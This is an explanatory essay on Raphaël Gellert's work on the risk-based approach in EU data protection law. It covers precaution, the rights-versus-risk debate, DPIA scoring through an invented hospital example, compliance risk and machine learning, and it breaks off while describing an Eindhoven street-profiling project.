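# Raphaël Gellert on the risk-based approach in data protection and the EU AI Act

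## Who is Raphaël Gellert, and why does he see data protection as risk regulation?

Raphaël Gellert is a legal scholar at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He has written mostly on data protection, the law governing what companies and public authorities may do with information about people, and especially on the role of risk in it. Risk has a large role in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It is central to the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Gellert's book *The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection* (2020) is about risk in the GDPR, and in 2021 he criticised the draft AI Act.

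Gellert starts by claiming that data protection belongs with food safety and chemicals law. In those fields the state acts against possible harms before they occur, and scholars call this kind of law risk regulation. If he is right, decades of argument about how to govern pesticides and food additives are relevant to governing databases, and we can also see the dispute during the GDPR's drafting, over whether the law should protect rights or manage risks, differently.

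### Career

Gellert joined the Research Group on Law, Science, Technology & Society (LSTS) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in June 2010, according to researchportal.be's *Raphaël Maurice Gellert*, his entry in a Belgian research directory. He finished his doctorate there in 2017, with a thesis on the links between law, regulation and risk. LSTS's *Raphael Gellert*, the profile on the group's own site, describes how he used the literature on risk and regulation to study data protection law and kept up a side interest in environmental law, with papers on smart electricity grids and nanotechnology.

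In 2015 he also co-founded the Brussels Laboratory for Data Protection & Privacy Impact Assessments (d.pia.lab). He left Brussels for a postdoctoral post at Tilburg University, where he worked on algorithmic regulation, and then became an assistant professor at Radboud University. Radboud's *Dr R.M. Gellert (Raphaël)* lists his current research subjects as unfair commercial practices online and dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

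### Risk, harm and two ways of regulating

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) presents the law as an extension and refinement of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The GDPR inherited principles from the directive such as purpose limitation, which obliges a controller to collect data for a stated purpose and keep to it, and data minimisation, which bars it from collecting more than that purpose needs. The word "risk" appears 8 times in the directive and 76 times in the GDPR. The GDPR also added accountability, the controller's duty to comply with the law and be able to show that it does.

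A risk is a possible harmful event, usually described by how likely it is and how severe its effects would be. Harm is the damage a person suffers if that event happens. If a clinic keeps patient files on a badly secured server, the possible theft of those files is a risk, and a patient losing their job after an employer reads them is a harm.

Harm can be defined narrowly or broadly. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a law firm's think tank, wanted privacy law to make more use of risk. Its paper *A Risk-based Approach to Privacy* (2014) counted as harm any negative impact on an individual, tangible or not, and any denial of fundamental rights. If violating a right counts as a harm, the rights-based and risk-based approaches are closer than the dispute over them suggests.

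The other distinction Gellert needs, between command and control and meta-regulation, comes from the study of regulation. Under command and control, the state sets fixed rules, such as speed limits, and punishes breaches. Under meta-regulation, the state makes organisations regulate themselves and supervises how they do it. For example, a railway company must run its own safety system, and an inspector checks whether that system is adequate. *A Personal data Value at Risk Approach* (2024), which draws on Gellert's book, defines meta-regulation as "the regulation of self-regulation". It warns that if data protection authorities do not properly check how organisations manage risk, the arrangement can easily fail, and the authorities themselves become a weak point in the protection of people's rights.

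### Data protection beside food and chemicals law

Gellert argued for seeing data protection as risk regulation in a 2015 article in *International Data Privacy Law*, *Data protection: a risk regulation?* Its abstract sets out the argument in three steps.

Gellert first reclassifies data protection as a legal framework for regulating risks. The classical explanation starts instead from informational privacy, roughly a person's claim to control what others know about them. Data protection resembles EU chemicals law, under which a manufacturer has to register many substances before selling them, whether or not anyone has ever fallen ill. Similarly, a controller must have a legal ground for processing, limit the data it collects and keep them secure, even if nobody has been harmed and no one would call the data private. Both bodies of law treat an activity as useful but potentially dangerous,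 and attach duties to the activity itself. Informational privacy explains these duties less well, because it would be odd for a law that only protected people's control over their secrets to impose the same basic duties on a florist who keeps a delivery list.

The analogy is more useful for understanding when the law intervenes than for calculating the danger. Toxicologists can often say what share of people a given dose of a substance will injure. Nobody has comparable figures for profiling or surveillance, and EU legislators have tended to define the risks of digital technology by their effect on fundamental rights, with little scientific measurement.

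In the second part of the article, Gellert discusses what he calls, in the article's abstract, a shift from the regulation of risk to regulation *through* risk. When the law regulates risk, the legislature writes rules to contain a danger. Regulation through risk uses risk analysis as the method of regulating, whatever the subject. The organisation identifies risks, ranks them, and decides what to do about each. Gellert hypothesises that this shift underlies the risk-based approach to data protection, which fits legal duties, or the reach of the law, to the level of risk.

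He labels the result "the risk management of everything". The phrase is the title of a 2004 pamphlet by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, who worried that organisations obliged to account for risks would end up managing the risks to their own reputation, budget and legal position. In data protection, the worry would be that a company asked to assess the danger to its customers ends up assessing its chances of a fine. The two risks can coincide, but a serious harm that is hard to trace back to the company may carry little risk of a fine, and people most need the law in such cases.

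One could accept the first movement and reject the second, and the article's argument depends on this distinction. Data protection can be risk regulation without letting companies run it by risk assessment. Food law is also risk regulation, and it contains many outright prohibitions. In his third movement, Gellert argues that if data protection regulates risks, it can also borrow other ways of regulating them, and he proposes precaution. He calls his answers on how to do this tentative.

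### Acting before the evidence is in

The precautionary principle in EU law permits protective measures before a danger is scientifically certain. Gellert first encountered it in environmental and health law, and he drew on it in his work on nanomaterials. In *The EU regulation of nanomaterials*, Gellert, Mantovani and de Hert (2015) reviewed the EU's legal instruments for these materials, which are engineered at a minute scale and whose effects on health and the environment researchers did not yet understand well. They concluded that the European legislator was not taking adequate account of the risks and, in particular, that measures to reduce them were missing. The Commission had acknowledged in 2008 that the precautionary principle applied to nanomaterials, and in 2012 that the gaps in knowledge needed to be filled. Yet the lack of information often served as an excuse for doing nothing,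 which Gellert and his co-authors call "paralysis by analysis".

That complaint is central to Gellert's view of precaution. In his view, ignorance should make regulators more careful, but they had used it to justify waiting.

He had applied the idea to privacy some years earlier. In *Precaution and privacy impact assessments as modes towards risk management*, Wright, Gellert and colleagues (2011) argued that organisations should use the precautionary principle as the framework for privacy impact assessments, which are studies of how a project may affect people's privacy. In *Can privacy impact assessment mitigate civil liability?*, Gellert and Dariusz Kloza (2012) again treated precaution as the foundation of such assessments, and suggested that a good one might help an organisation show in court that it was not at fault.

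The 2011 chapter, published in the European Commission's *Towards Responsible Research and Innovation in the Information and Communication Technologies*, explains what precaution involves. Its four authors distinguish proven risks from potential ones. When a danger is known, prevention is enough, because the authorities know what causes the damage and can plan against it. Precaution is for cases where it is uncertain whether the danger exists at all. Their main example is the ban on British beef exports during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. The European Court of Justice held in 1998 that where the existence or extent of a risk to health is uncertain, the EU institutions may take protective measures without waiting for the reality and seriousness of the risk to become fully apparent.

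They adopt the philosopher René von Schomberg's definition, under which an assessment of the available science must come first. If there are reasonable grounds for concern and uncertainty remains, the authorities may adopt provisional measures that are proportionate to their chosen level of protection and open to revision as knowledge improves. The authorities must still weigh costs and benefits, giving priority to health and the environment.

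In data protection, this would mean that regulators could act against a new kind of profiling on reasonable suspicion. Developers would have to show that their technology is harmless, which the chapter lists among the benefits people commonly claim for privacy impact assessments. The people exposed to the risk would also have a say. The argument for this is partly democratic, since political decisions about risk affect citizens first, and they often had no chance to vote on them. The other reason is that when the evidence is incomplete, even a minority view may add something that is missing.

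Two difficulties remain. The first is that the principle, stated this way, only permits authorities to act early, and the four authors accept that doing nothing can also be a valid response, as can paying for research or informing the public. They consider the level of risk a society should accept an eminently political decision, so precaution moves the argument earlier without settling it. The second difficulty is specific to privacy. Provisional measures make sense for beef because researchers will eventually find out how the disease spreads, but it is less clear what finding would ever settle whether a profiling system erodes people's autonomy. The chapter partly addresses this by pointing out that the principle had already spread from health and the environment to consumer protection and broader social questions, including changes in moral principles. These are precedents for the extension,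 but they don't show what would end the provisional phase.

### Are rights and risks opposed?

While the EU institutions negotiated the GDPR, commentators tended to divide into two camps that saw each other as opposites. Supporters of a rights-based approach wanted every person to have the same legal protection whatever the level of risk. Supporters of a risk-based approach thought the traditional principles were not working for big data and wanted organisations to judge each use of data by its likely benefits and harms.

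In *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), Gellert argued that the two are much more alike than this. He wrote that both aim to manage the risks that data processing creates, and that both do so in exactly the same way, through two balancing tests, the second of which includes measures to reduce the risk. Lawyers call these measures safeguards, while risk managers call them risk reduction or mitigation.

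EU data protection law, for example, allows a company to process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override. A shop that wants to analyse purchase histories would weigh its commercial interest against its customers' privacy. If the result is doubtful, it can add protections, such as removing names and offering an easy way to object, and then weigh the two again. Lawyers would call this a proportionality assessment, but every step is also familiar from risk management.

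For Gellert, the rights-based and risk-based approaches differ in when risks are managed. The rights-based approach manages them from the outset, once and for all. When legislators adopted data minimisation, they in effect decided that hoarding data is dangerous enough to forbid generally, and no controller may revisit that decision for its own database. The risk-based approach manages risks case by case, with measures tailored to each.

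This correction is helpful, and it differs from what others were writing. Böröcz's *Risk to the right to the protection of personal data* (2016), published in the same journal issue, presented the risk-based approach as one of the GDPR's novelties. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025) is closer to Gellert's view. It calls the whole debate questionable on the ground that the GDPR measures a risk by its impact on people's rights, so risk and rights cannot be separated.

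A sceptic can answer that the similarity shows little, because almost any legal rule results from somebody weighing advantages against dangers. If that is enough to make a rule risk management, then criminal law manages risks as well. The dispute was about who does the weighing. Claudia Quelle addressed this in *The 'Risk Revolution' in EU Data Protection Law* (2017). She argued that the risk-based approach makes controllers responsible not only for improving on the legislature's rules but also for second-guessing them in the case at hand. She also found that the two approaches conflict in the GDPR's third chapter, which contains the rights of individuals, such as the right to see one's own data. A person has these rights in full even when the processing is nearly harmless, so a controller cannot adjust them to the level of risk.

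Industry's advocates denied wanting any such power. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014) insisted that risk management changes neither rights nor obligations and only helps organisations set priorities and calibrate their efforts. Gellert's 2016 abstract describes a more radical approach, which replaces the traditional principles with risk analysis. People may disagree over whether rights and risks are compatible partly because they have different versions of the risk-based approach in mind.

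Gellert himself had some reservations about the convergence. *A risk to a right?* (van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit, 2016) warned that merging risks and rights as the draft GDPR proposed could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. This seems to conflict with the claim that the law has always managed risks, but the two positions are compatible if timing matters. The steps may be the same, but when a company performs them case by case, a right can turn from something a person may insist on into one of the interests the company weighs. The debate over balancing continued in 2017, when the *European Data Protection Law Review* printed *On Risk, Balancing, and Data Protection* (Gellert, 2017), a response to the Tilburg researcher Bart van der Sloot, followed directly by *Ten Questions about Balancing* (van der Sloot, 2017).

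### A distinctive form of meta-regulation

Gellert's 2020 book, *The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection*, grew out of his doctorate and moves the question to regulation theory. According to its abstract, the risk-based approach is the latest in a series of regulation models, and the chapters follow that history. Data protection began as command and control. When that model ran into problems, policymakers turned to meta-regulation, which in data protection took the form of the risk-based approach. This approach gives organisations that process data more responsibility for their own compliance, which they manage with risk management tools.

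The publisher's description calls this a *sui generis* (one of a kind) implementation of meta-regulation. Jan Tomíšek, a Czech lawyer and doctoral researcher at Masaryk University, gives the best explanation of why in his review, *Gellert, R.: The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection* (2022). Pure meta-regulation would set only the goals and leave organisations to choose the standards and the means. By Tomíšek's account of the argument, the GDPR stops well short of that because it fixes many of the measures in advance. A controller must have a legal ground, minimise the data, limit how long it keeps them, inform people and secure its systems. It must do all of these things whatever the level of risk, which affects only how it does them.

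The GDPR is a hybrid that adds self-regulation to a minimum set of fixed duties. Gellert does not regard this as a defect, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, which may justify a minimum standard for everyone. But he adds that lawyers should examine the individual principles critically, because some may be less universal than they seem. The hybrid also shapes his reading of "risk" in the GDPR, which he takes to mean primarily the danger of poor compliance. He and Quelle largely agree on the structure of the law, since she too found that none of the controller's obligations were fully risk-based to start with. They disagree about whether the fixed and flexible duties can coexist.

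Tomíšek's review is favourable, and he raises no serious objection of his own. The most useful part is his account of Gellert's own doubts about the risk-based approach. Whoever assesses the risks decides which ones to consider and gives them weights that often have no objective basis. The approach also assumes that controllers are best placed to judge the dangers of their own processing. Tomíšek adds from legal practice that many have neither the expertise nor the money to do so, because the GDPR covers so many kinds of organisation. Gellert also points to the financial sector, where regulators applied and enforced a similar approach too liberally, with bad results.

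These caveats are serious for a model that depends on self-assessment, and they make the supervising authority crucial. They also qualify the book's closing suggestion, as reported by Tomíšek, that the rights-based and risk-based approaches may be hard to tell apart in day-to-day procedure and that the real difference may lie in the ideas behind them. That may well be true for a small firm filling in a form, but for the person whose data it holds, a good deal still depends on whether anyone checks the form and on what the firm understood by a risk. In *What could possibly go wrong?* (2024), Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi still listed insufficient clarity about what a risk is among the key challenges of EU data protection law.

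## What does "risk" mean in the GDPR, and can an impact assessment measure it?

The GDPR does not define risk, although several of its duties depend on what the term means. Article 24 requires every controller to take measures suited to the nature, scope, context and purposes of its processing, and to the risks, "of varying likelihood and severity", to people's rights and freedoms. Article 25 applies a similar standard to the design of systems, and Article 32 to their security. In these three articles, the level of risk determines how much a controller must do. Under Article 35, it also determines whether the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of a project's dangers before the project starts.

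The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, partly explain what "risk" means. Recital 75 lists possible harms, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation. Under recital 76, controllers should judge risk objectively, by its likelihood and severity. Under recital 84, the DPIA is meant to improve compliance, and controllers should use its results when they choose their measures.

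In *What could possibly go wrong?*, Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi conclude from the text that the risk is always a risk to people. Risks to the controller, such as a fine or bad publicity, belong in a separate exercise. The three also conclude that all fundamental rights count, including freedom of expression and the right to a fair trial, not only privacy.

### A hospital carries out a DPIA

Suppose a hospital wants to send the records of 40,000 patients to an analytics company. The company's model will predict which patients are most likely to need urgent care after they go home, and nurses will call the highest-ranked patients first. The hospital is the controller, so it must carry out the DPIA, though the company has to help.

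The hospital first has to find out whether it needs a DPIA. Article 35 names three situations that always require one: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about them, large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The hospital falls under the second. For less obvious cases, EU regulators published nine warning signs in 2017. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that a project with two of them will usually need an assessment. The hospital's project has at least four: sensitive data, large-scale processing, vulnerable people, and a model that scores them.

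The hospital then describes the project. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has drafted a standard form for this. Its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has fields for each type of data, its purpose, its recipients and how long the controller will keep it.

The hospital next assesses necessity and proportionality. For necessity, it checks whether the model works and whether something less intrusive would work as well. If the model performs as well on twelve coded fields as on full medical notes, the hospital has no good reason to send the notes. For proportionality, it weighs the project's benefits against how far the project restricts patients' rights and freedoms. Only after these assessments does it list the risks, estimate them, choose measures against them and estimate the risk that remains.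 It must also take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek patients' views "where appropriate".

If the remaining risk is acceptable, the project can go ahead. If it is still high, the hospital must drop the project or consult the data protection authority under Article 36 before starting. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more in complex cases, and it can ban the processing. A controller that skips a required DPIA or consultation risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2022 the Dutch authority fined the national police, under a law related to the GDPR, for failing to do a DPIA before sending camera cars into Rotterdam to detect breaches of social distancing.

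### Scoring the risks

The EDPB's *Explainer* (2026) to the template gives the usual formula for risk, which is likelihood times severity, often on a scale of two to five levels. Suppose the hospital uses four levels for each and treats a product of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 8 as medium and 9 or more as high. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Expected harm if each severity level is 10 times worse | Expected harm if each severity level is 100 times worse |
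|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal the records and publish them | 2 | 4 | 8 (medium) | 10 | 10,000 |
| The model ranks a patient too low, who then waits too long for care | 3 | 3 | 9 (high) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Patients lose control over who knows their medical history | 4 | 2 | 8 (medium) | 10 | 100 |

The choice of harms already affects the outcome. If the hospital leaves the assessment to its security team, the team may well list only the theft. Replacing names with codes might lower the severity of a theft from 4 to 2, and the project would go ahead with a low score of 4. But codes don't protect the patient in the second row, because the model makes the same mistakes with coded records. The hospital would need another measure, such as having a nurse check the low rankings, which might reduce the likelihood to 2 and the product to 6. Without such a measure, a high risk remains and the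 hospital must consult the authority.

The choice of method matters as much. The levels are only ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. The last two columns show the expected harm, on the same facts, under two assumptions about what the levels stand for. In both, the four likelihood levels mean 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. If each level of severity is ten times as bad as the one below (1, 10, 100, 1,000), the theft has an expected harm of 1% × 1,000 = 10, and so do the other two. If each level is a hundred times as bad, the theft becomes ten times worse than the ranking error, which came first under the simple formula.

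The EDPB corrects for part of this by noting that controllers may have to treat a risk as unacceptable if the harm would be extremely serious, even if they expect it to be rare. The theft could therefore block the project despite its medium score. The template also lets controllers account for factors that raise or lower a risk, such as a very large number of people or their dependence on the controller. But the EDPB doesn't fix the size of these adjustments, and controllers may choose their own scales and thresholds as long as they explain them.

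Gellert's complaint in the 2020 book about weights with no objective basis applies here too. He had made a similar point in *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), concluding that how the GDPR defines risk is somewhat irrelevant and that the methodology and the type of risk it deals with matter most. The hospital's table supports that conclusion. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi likewise think that controllers cannot fully achieve the objectivity that recital 76 calls for, because they know too little about likelihoods, differ in their attitudes to risk, and are inclined to conclude that they have done enough.

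### Gellert's answer: compliance risk

The third row of the table has a different problem, because it describes a consequence that is certain to happen as if it were a risk. Patients lose some control over their records once the hospital sends them, so there is no likelihood to estimate. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi list this among the common mistakes in DPIAs.

The main objection to scoring risk is that a fundamental right cannot depend on a score. Böröcz explains that processing someone's data limits a fundamental right, and that under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights a limitation is lawful only if it has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right and is proportionate. On this view, the hospital either may send the records or may not, and a patient whose case scores 4 has the same right as one whose case scores 12. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, tried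 to calm such worries by stating that the risk-based approach only scales the effort that goes into compliance and does not replace rights and principles.

This reassurance puzzled Gellert because, if risk only concerns compliance, it is unclear why Article 35 refers to risks to people's rights and freedoms. Claudia Quelle had noticed the contradiction in 2015, and thought the wording might mean that following the data protection principles and reducing the risks to people's rights are two distinct things. *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk* (Gellert, 2017) doubts that anyone could keep them distinct. If they are different, Gellert asked, what are these rights and freedoms, and how does protecting them differ from protecting the person's data?

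Gellert hypothesizes that risk in the GDPR means compliance risk. The controller estimates how likely its processing is to fail to comply with the GDPR and how serious the failure would be. It takes violations of people's rights into account at the next step, risk management, when it decides whether to go ahead and with what safeguards. It has to do so because these violations are consequences of poor compliance. According to the 2018 article, the lower the compliance, the higher the consequences for people's rights.

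Under this method, the hospital would start with different questions: whether it has a legal ground for sharing the records, whether its contract binds the supplier, and whether it is sending notes that the model never uses. If the answers are bad, the risk is high even if nobody hacks the records. This approach answers the objection about scores quite well, because no score decides whether a patient has a right. The principles apply to everyone, and the hospital is assessed on how well it follows them.

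### Is the argument circular?

Making risk depend on how well the hospital complies can look circular. Under Article 32, the hospital complies if its security is appropriate to the risk, so it would have to know the risk before it could tell whether it complies, and the risk would itself depend on the answer.

The GDPR's fixed duties partly solve Gellert's circularity problem. The hospital can check whether it has a legal ground and a deletion date without scoring any risks. Fixed duties help less with the flexible duties in Articles 24, 25 and 32, where he needs some idea of harm that doesn't itself come from compliance. He more or less supplies one, since he accepts that possible violations of people's rights help to determine what compliance means in practice. I would therefore not call the circle vicious, but accepting this means that compliance no longer explains risk on its own. To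 decide what security is appropriate, the hospital has to know that someone could lose their job if their psychiatric diagnosis were published.

Harm that occurs despite full compliance is a harder problem for him. The EDPB distinguishes dangers that arise when something deviates from the "intended, compliant state" from dangers that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed and all actors follow the rules". The ranking error can be of the second kind. A hospital with a sound legal ground, excellent security and honest information for patients will still leave some patients waiting too long, because no predictive model is always right.

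Gellert could reply that the GDPR also requires fairness, accuracy and proportionality, so a model that harms many patients does not comply. But that reply doesn't cover a model that helps far more patients than it fails, where the processing may be entirely lawful and still leave a few people worse off. If he stretched "compliance" to cover their case too, his thesis would be true by definition and of no use to the hospital. It seems better to admit that some risks to people are not compliance risks, and to keep the thesis as a good rule of thumb for the many harms that do start with a breach.

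Other scholars reject the thesis more firmly. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, citing Katerina Demetzou, report the objection that reducing risk to the chance of non-compliance goes against both the wording of the GDPR and the role it gives risk. The point about wording is strong, since Article 35 refers to rights and freedoms, which a pure compliance check would not need to mention. But part of the disagreement is only about terminology. Elsewhere in their article, the three use "compliance risk" for the controller's own exposure to fines, lawsuits and loss of reputation, whereas Gellert means a danger to the people whose data the controller holds.

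Kloza and his co-authors also disagree with Gellert, in effect, about what a DPIA is. Gellert relies on risk management to take people's rights into account. On their reading of the GDPR, controllers must assess risks in the DPIA, but deciding what to do about them belongs to a separate process. If they are right, Gellert has put the rights and freedoms in the wrong process. But the GDPR's text gives him some support, because Article 35 lists the planned safeguards among the minimum contents of a DPIA.

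### What happens to a right when it becomes a risk

A year before the compliance risk paper, Gellert had examined the same phrase in a 2016 article with Niels van Dijk and Kjetil Rommetveit. The article treated "risk to a right" as the epitome of a shift from classical legal practice to risk-based approaches. The three had been working on the phrase since the GDPR was a draft. Their conference paper treated it as a new notion, which the Commission had introduced in 2012 by requiring assessments where processing presented "specific risks" to people's rights and freedoms.

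In the hospital example, that shift could mean losing a judgment on each patient's own case. A patient who was harmed because the model ranked her too low can sue, and a judge then hears both sides and decides whether the hospital violated her rights. In the DPIA, the hospital alone estimates the risk in advance, for 40,000 people at once. Her injury is part of a likelihood score of 2 or 3, and an acceptable average doesn't settle whether the hospital violated her rights.

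The researchers sought to find gaps in DPIAs and fill them with lessons from other practices and kinds of expertise. A Brussels project on the same notion, co-led by van Dijk with Gellert as a collaborator, planned to map how different sectors relate risks to rights and to test the map on smart electricity grids. Gellert's later idea of compliance risk addresses much of the worry, since it keeps the principles out of the bargaining. It does less to address the problem that the hospital still judges its own project.

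An assessment can also be used as evidence in court. In *Can privacy impact assessment mitigate civil liability?* (2012), Gellert and Kloza suggested that a good assessment might support a development risk defence. This defence protects a producer who could not have discovered a danger given the state of knowledge at the time, and a careful assessment records what an organisation could have known.

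Kloza returned to a related point with D'hulst and Aouadi, arguing that identifying risks is an obligation of means, which a controller fulfils by making a reasonable effort, even if it misses something that later happens. Under the GDPR, a controller escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A claimant has to show actual damage, not just a breach of the law.

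This seems fair to controllers, but it also gives them a reason to be careful about what they write down. A hospital that recorded the ranking error as a high risk and went ahead without the nurse has produced the patient's best evidence. It may be tempted to rate the risk low instead, but that isn't safe either. Rijo reports that the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under Article 35.

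### Better lists, and new guidance in 2026

Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi think much of the trouble starts when assessors identify risks. Assessors describe them vaguely, confuse an event with its consequences, tick boxes on a ready-made form, or estimate severity but forget likelihood. They propose a database of "negative consequences", a term they choose because it also covers harms outside data protection law, such as harms to groups. Each entry would have tags, such as the type of vulnerable person affected, so a hospital could filter for dangers to patients.

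Case law would be one source of entries for the database. The authors counted 181 data protection judgments of the EU Court of Justice, 90 of which mention risk. In a 2023 case about access to medical records, for example, the Court recognised that a doctor's summary might leave out or misreport some of the data. Such a database would make it harder for the hospital to overlook the second row of its table, but would not settle whether the severity in that row is 2 or 4.

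The three also blame poor forms and templates that anyone can download for free, a problem the EU has started to address. The EDPB adopted a draft template on 10 March 2026 and, according to its consultation page, invited comments until 9 June. Once the final version is ready, national authorities are to adopt it as their only template or make their own compatible with it. The template standardises what controllers write down, but they can still use the assessment method they prefer.

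The Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal to simplify EU digital law, could go further by changing the GDPR itself. It would require the EDPB to write EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, along with a template and a methodology, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, gave the wider proposal conditional support in February 2026, according to the legal news site Lexgo. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. Article 35 had therefore not yet changed.

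If Gellert is right that the method matters more than the definition, the methodology is the most important item on that list. It could stop a hospital from choosing whichever scale gives the answer it wants. The EDPB would then have to decide how much worse losing a job is than losing control of a medical file, or explain why controllers should keep deciding that themselves.

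## Does the legal concept of personal data fit machine learning?

The hospital's patient records are personal data, so the GDPR covers them. It is less clear what the law can do about the model that the analytics company trains on them. In *Comparing definitions of data and information in data protection law and machine learning* (online 2020, print 2022), Gellert argues that data protection law regulates machine learning badly because the law regulates the communication of knowledge, whereas machine learning produces new knowledge.

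### Data, information and knowledge

Legal scholars have borrowed a scheme from information theory that distinguishes data, information and knowledge. Data are signs, such as the letters and numbers in a file. Information is what the signs mean to the person who interprets them, and knowledge is what that person gains as a result. Lee Bygrave, a data protection scholar, used this scheme to explain the legal concept of personal data.

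Gellert thinks the legal concept of personal data separates data from information too neatly. Following the information scientists Rafael Capurro and Birger Hjørland, he treats information as both the sign and the knowledge it produces. For example, a dot on a radar screen is information about an aircraft because it reliably tracks the aircraft's position, and it leads to knowledge when an operator reads it. He says the word "data" came to mean the sign largely by historical accident. More important for his argument, the legal concept and his own account both describe communication, in which signs carry an existing fact to someone.

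Gellert finds the same model in the GDPR. The regulation defines personal data as "any information" relating to a person, which makes data and information the same thing. Someone has to interpret a sign to see that it relates to a person. The GDPR's examples of processing include recording, storage, retrieval, disclosure and erasure, which is roughly what computers did with records in the 1970s. Frits Hondius, one of the field's founders, observed in 1975 that most data protection laws set out their rules in the same sequence as computer operations. Gellert adds that principles such as data minimisation assume that less data means less harm.

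### What a magazine publisher can learn

Gellert uses an example from a 1996 data mining textbook to show what machine learning does differently. A magazine publisher wants to find groups of readers to target with advertising. It starts with its invoices, which list each client's number, name, address, subscription date and magazine. It adds dates of birth, incomes, credit, and whether each reader owns a house or a car. Then it replaces birth dates with ten-year age classes, addresses with four area codes, and "yes" or "no" with 1 or 0. Finally, it merges the transactions so that each reader has one row, with a 1 or 0 for each magazine.

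In Gellert's view, this restructuring turns data into information in machine learning. Each item is one feature of a reader, and the table is meaningful because its structure suits the task, even if nobody looks at it. An algorithm might now find that car owners in their thirties tend to buy comics. The publisher would then have produced knowledge that it could not have retrieved, because no invoice contained that fact.

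The example also suggests a weakness in data minimisation, because coarser data are not always safer. The publisher no longer needs exact addresses or birth dates, yet the coarser table is better for profiling than the original. Minimisation could still have stopped the publisher from buying the income data.

### Is training just another processing operation?

The GDPR already covers all this, because it defines processing as "any operation" on personal data and its list of operations only gives examples. Gellert expressly leaves questions of scope aside. He objects that the law's safeguards largely miss the learning itself.

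Gellert relies here on David Lehr and Paul Ohm, who divide machine learning into eight stages: defining the problem, collecting data, cleaning it, reviewing summary statistics, partitioning the data, selecting a model, training it and deploying it. Article 22, the GDPR's main provision on automated decisions, lets people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can exercise these rights only at deployment, after developers have made the choices that shaped the model.

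One such choice is how closely the model should fit its training data. A model that fits too closely works poorly on new cases, a problem called overfitting. Lehr and Ohm argue that an overfitted model can discriminate even if its training data were free of bias. Regulators' guidance on Article 22 recommends auditing datasets for bias, but such an audit would miss discrimination caused by overfitting.

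This doesn't quite establish Gellert's conclusion that data protection law cannot regulate machine learning adequately. Under Recital 71, controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling and prevent discriminatory effects, and a DPIA must come before the processing. A regulator could raise overfitting under either. But recitals are not binding, and neither text explains what a sound procedure is. The narrower claim that the GDPR has few rules about training is much easier to defend.

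Gellert proposes to base new rules on the steps of machine learning, as the first data protection laws followed the steps of computing. Such rules might let people anticipate which profiles others could apply to them, and might set requirements for the structure of datasets or for the analysis itself. He also considers radically reinterpreting "personal data". He calls these only suggestions and leaves open whether they belong in data protection, consumer law, anti-discrimination law or the rules on scientific research. The AI Act later set requirements for training data, but only for high-risk systems.

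### Two meanings of "information"

The GDPR can also apply to information that its duties fit poorly from the start. In *The Concept of 'Information'*, Hallinan and Gellert (2020) argue that the concept of information has two roles in the GDPR: it helps determine whether the law applies, and it is what legislators had in mind when they wrote the duties. In their view, the concept is much broader in the first role than in the second, and this difference makes the law less effective.

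For example, a laboratory that sequences a patient's genome processes personal data and must explain the processing to the patient. The GDPR's transparency rules are based on the assumption that it can do this once, at the start. But the meaning of the sequence depends on what geneticists know, and in ten years researchers may find a disease risk in it that nobody could have mentioned earlier.

Treating blood samples as personal data has stranger results. The European Court of Human Rights has treated cell samples this way since 2008, although EU regulators took the opposite view in 2007. If the court's view also applies under the GDPR, a patient's right to a copy of their data could oblige a laboratory to reproduce the DNA at great expense and send the patient a sample they cannot read.

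Hallinan and Gellert's AI example is the neural network. A controller must keep personal data accurate and erase them when the law requires it, which is difficult if no human can understand the information inside the network. This example is less convincing than the genome, since a controller can often check a network's inputs and outputs. Hallinan and Gellert acknowledge that other scholars had already discussed the problem as one of algorithmic transparency, and they leave open whether their own framing adds new insight. They think official guidance and national exceptions can solve some of these problems, but legislators may eventually have to write separate rules for different kinds of information.

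### Profiling a street in Eindhoven

Sometimes the GDPR may not apply at all. Galič and Gellert (2020) studied the Stratumseind Living Lab, a project on a nightlife street with around 50 establishments in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. The city, the police, universities and technology companies wanted to attract visitors and reduce disorder. Maša Galič's *Atmospheric Profiling and Surveillance in the Stratumseind Living Lab* (2024) describes two parts of the project. CityPulse combined data from cameras, microphones and other sources to detect a bad atmosphere and, if necessary, alert the police. De-escalate tried to calm people by changing the street lighting.

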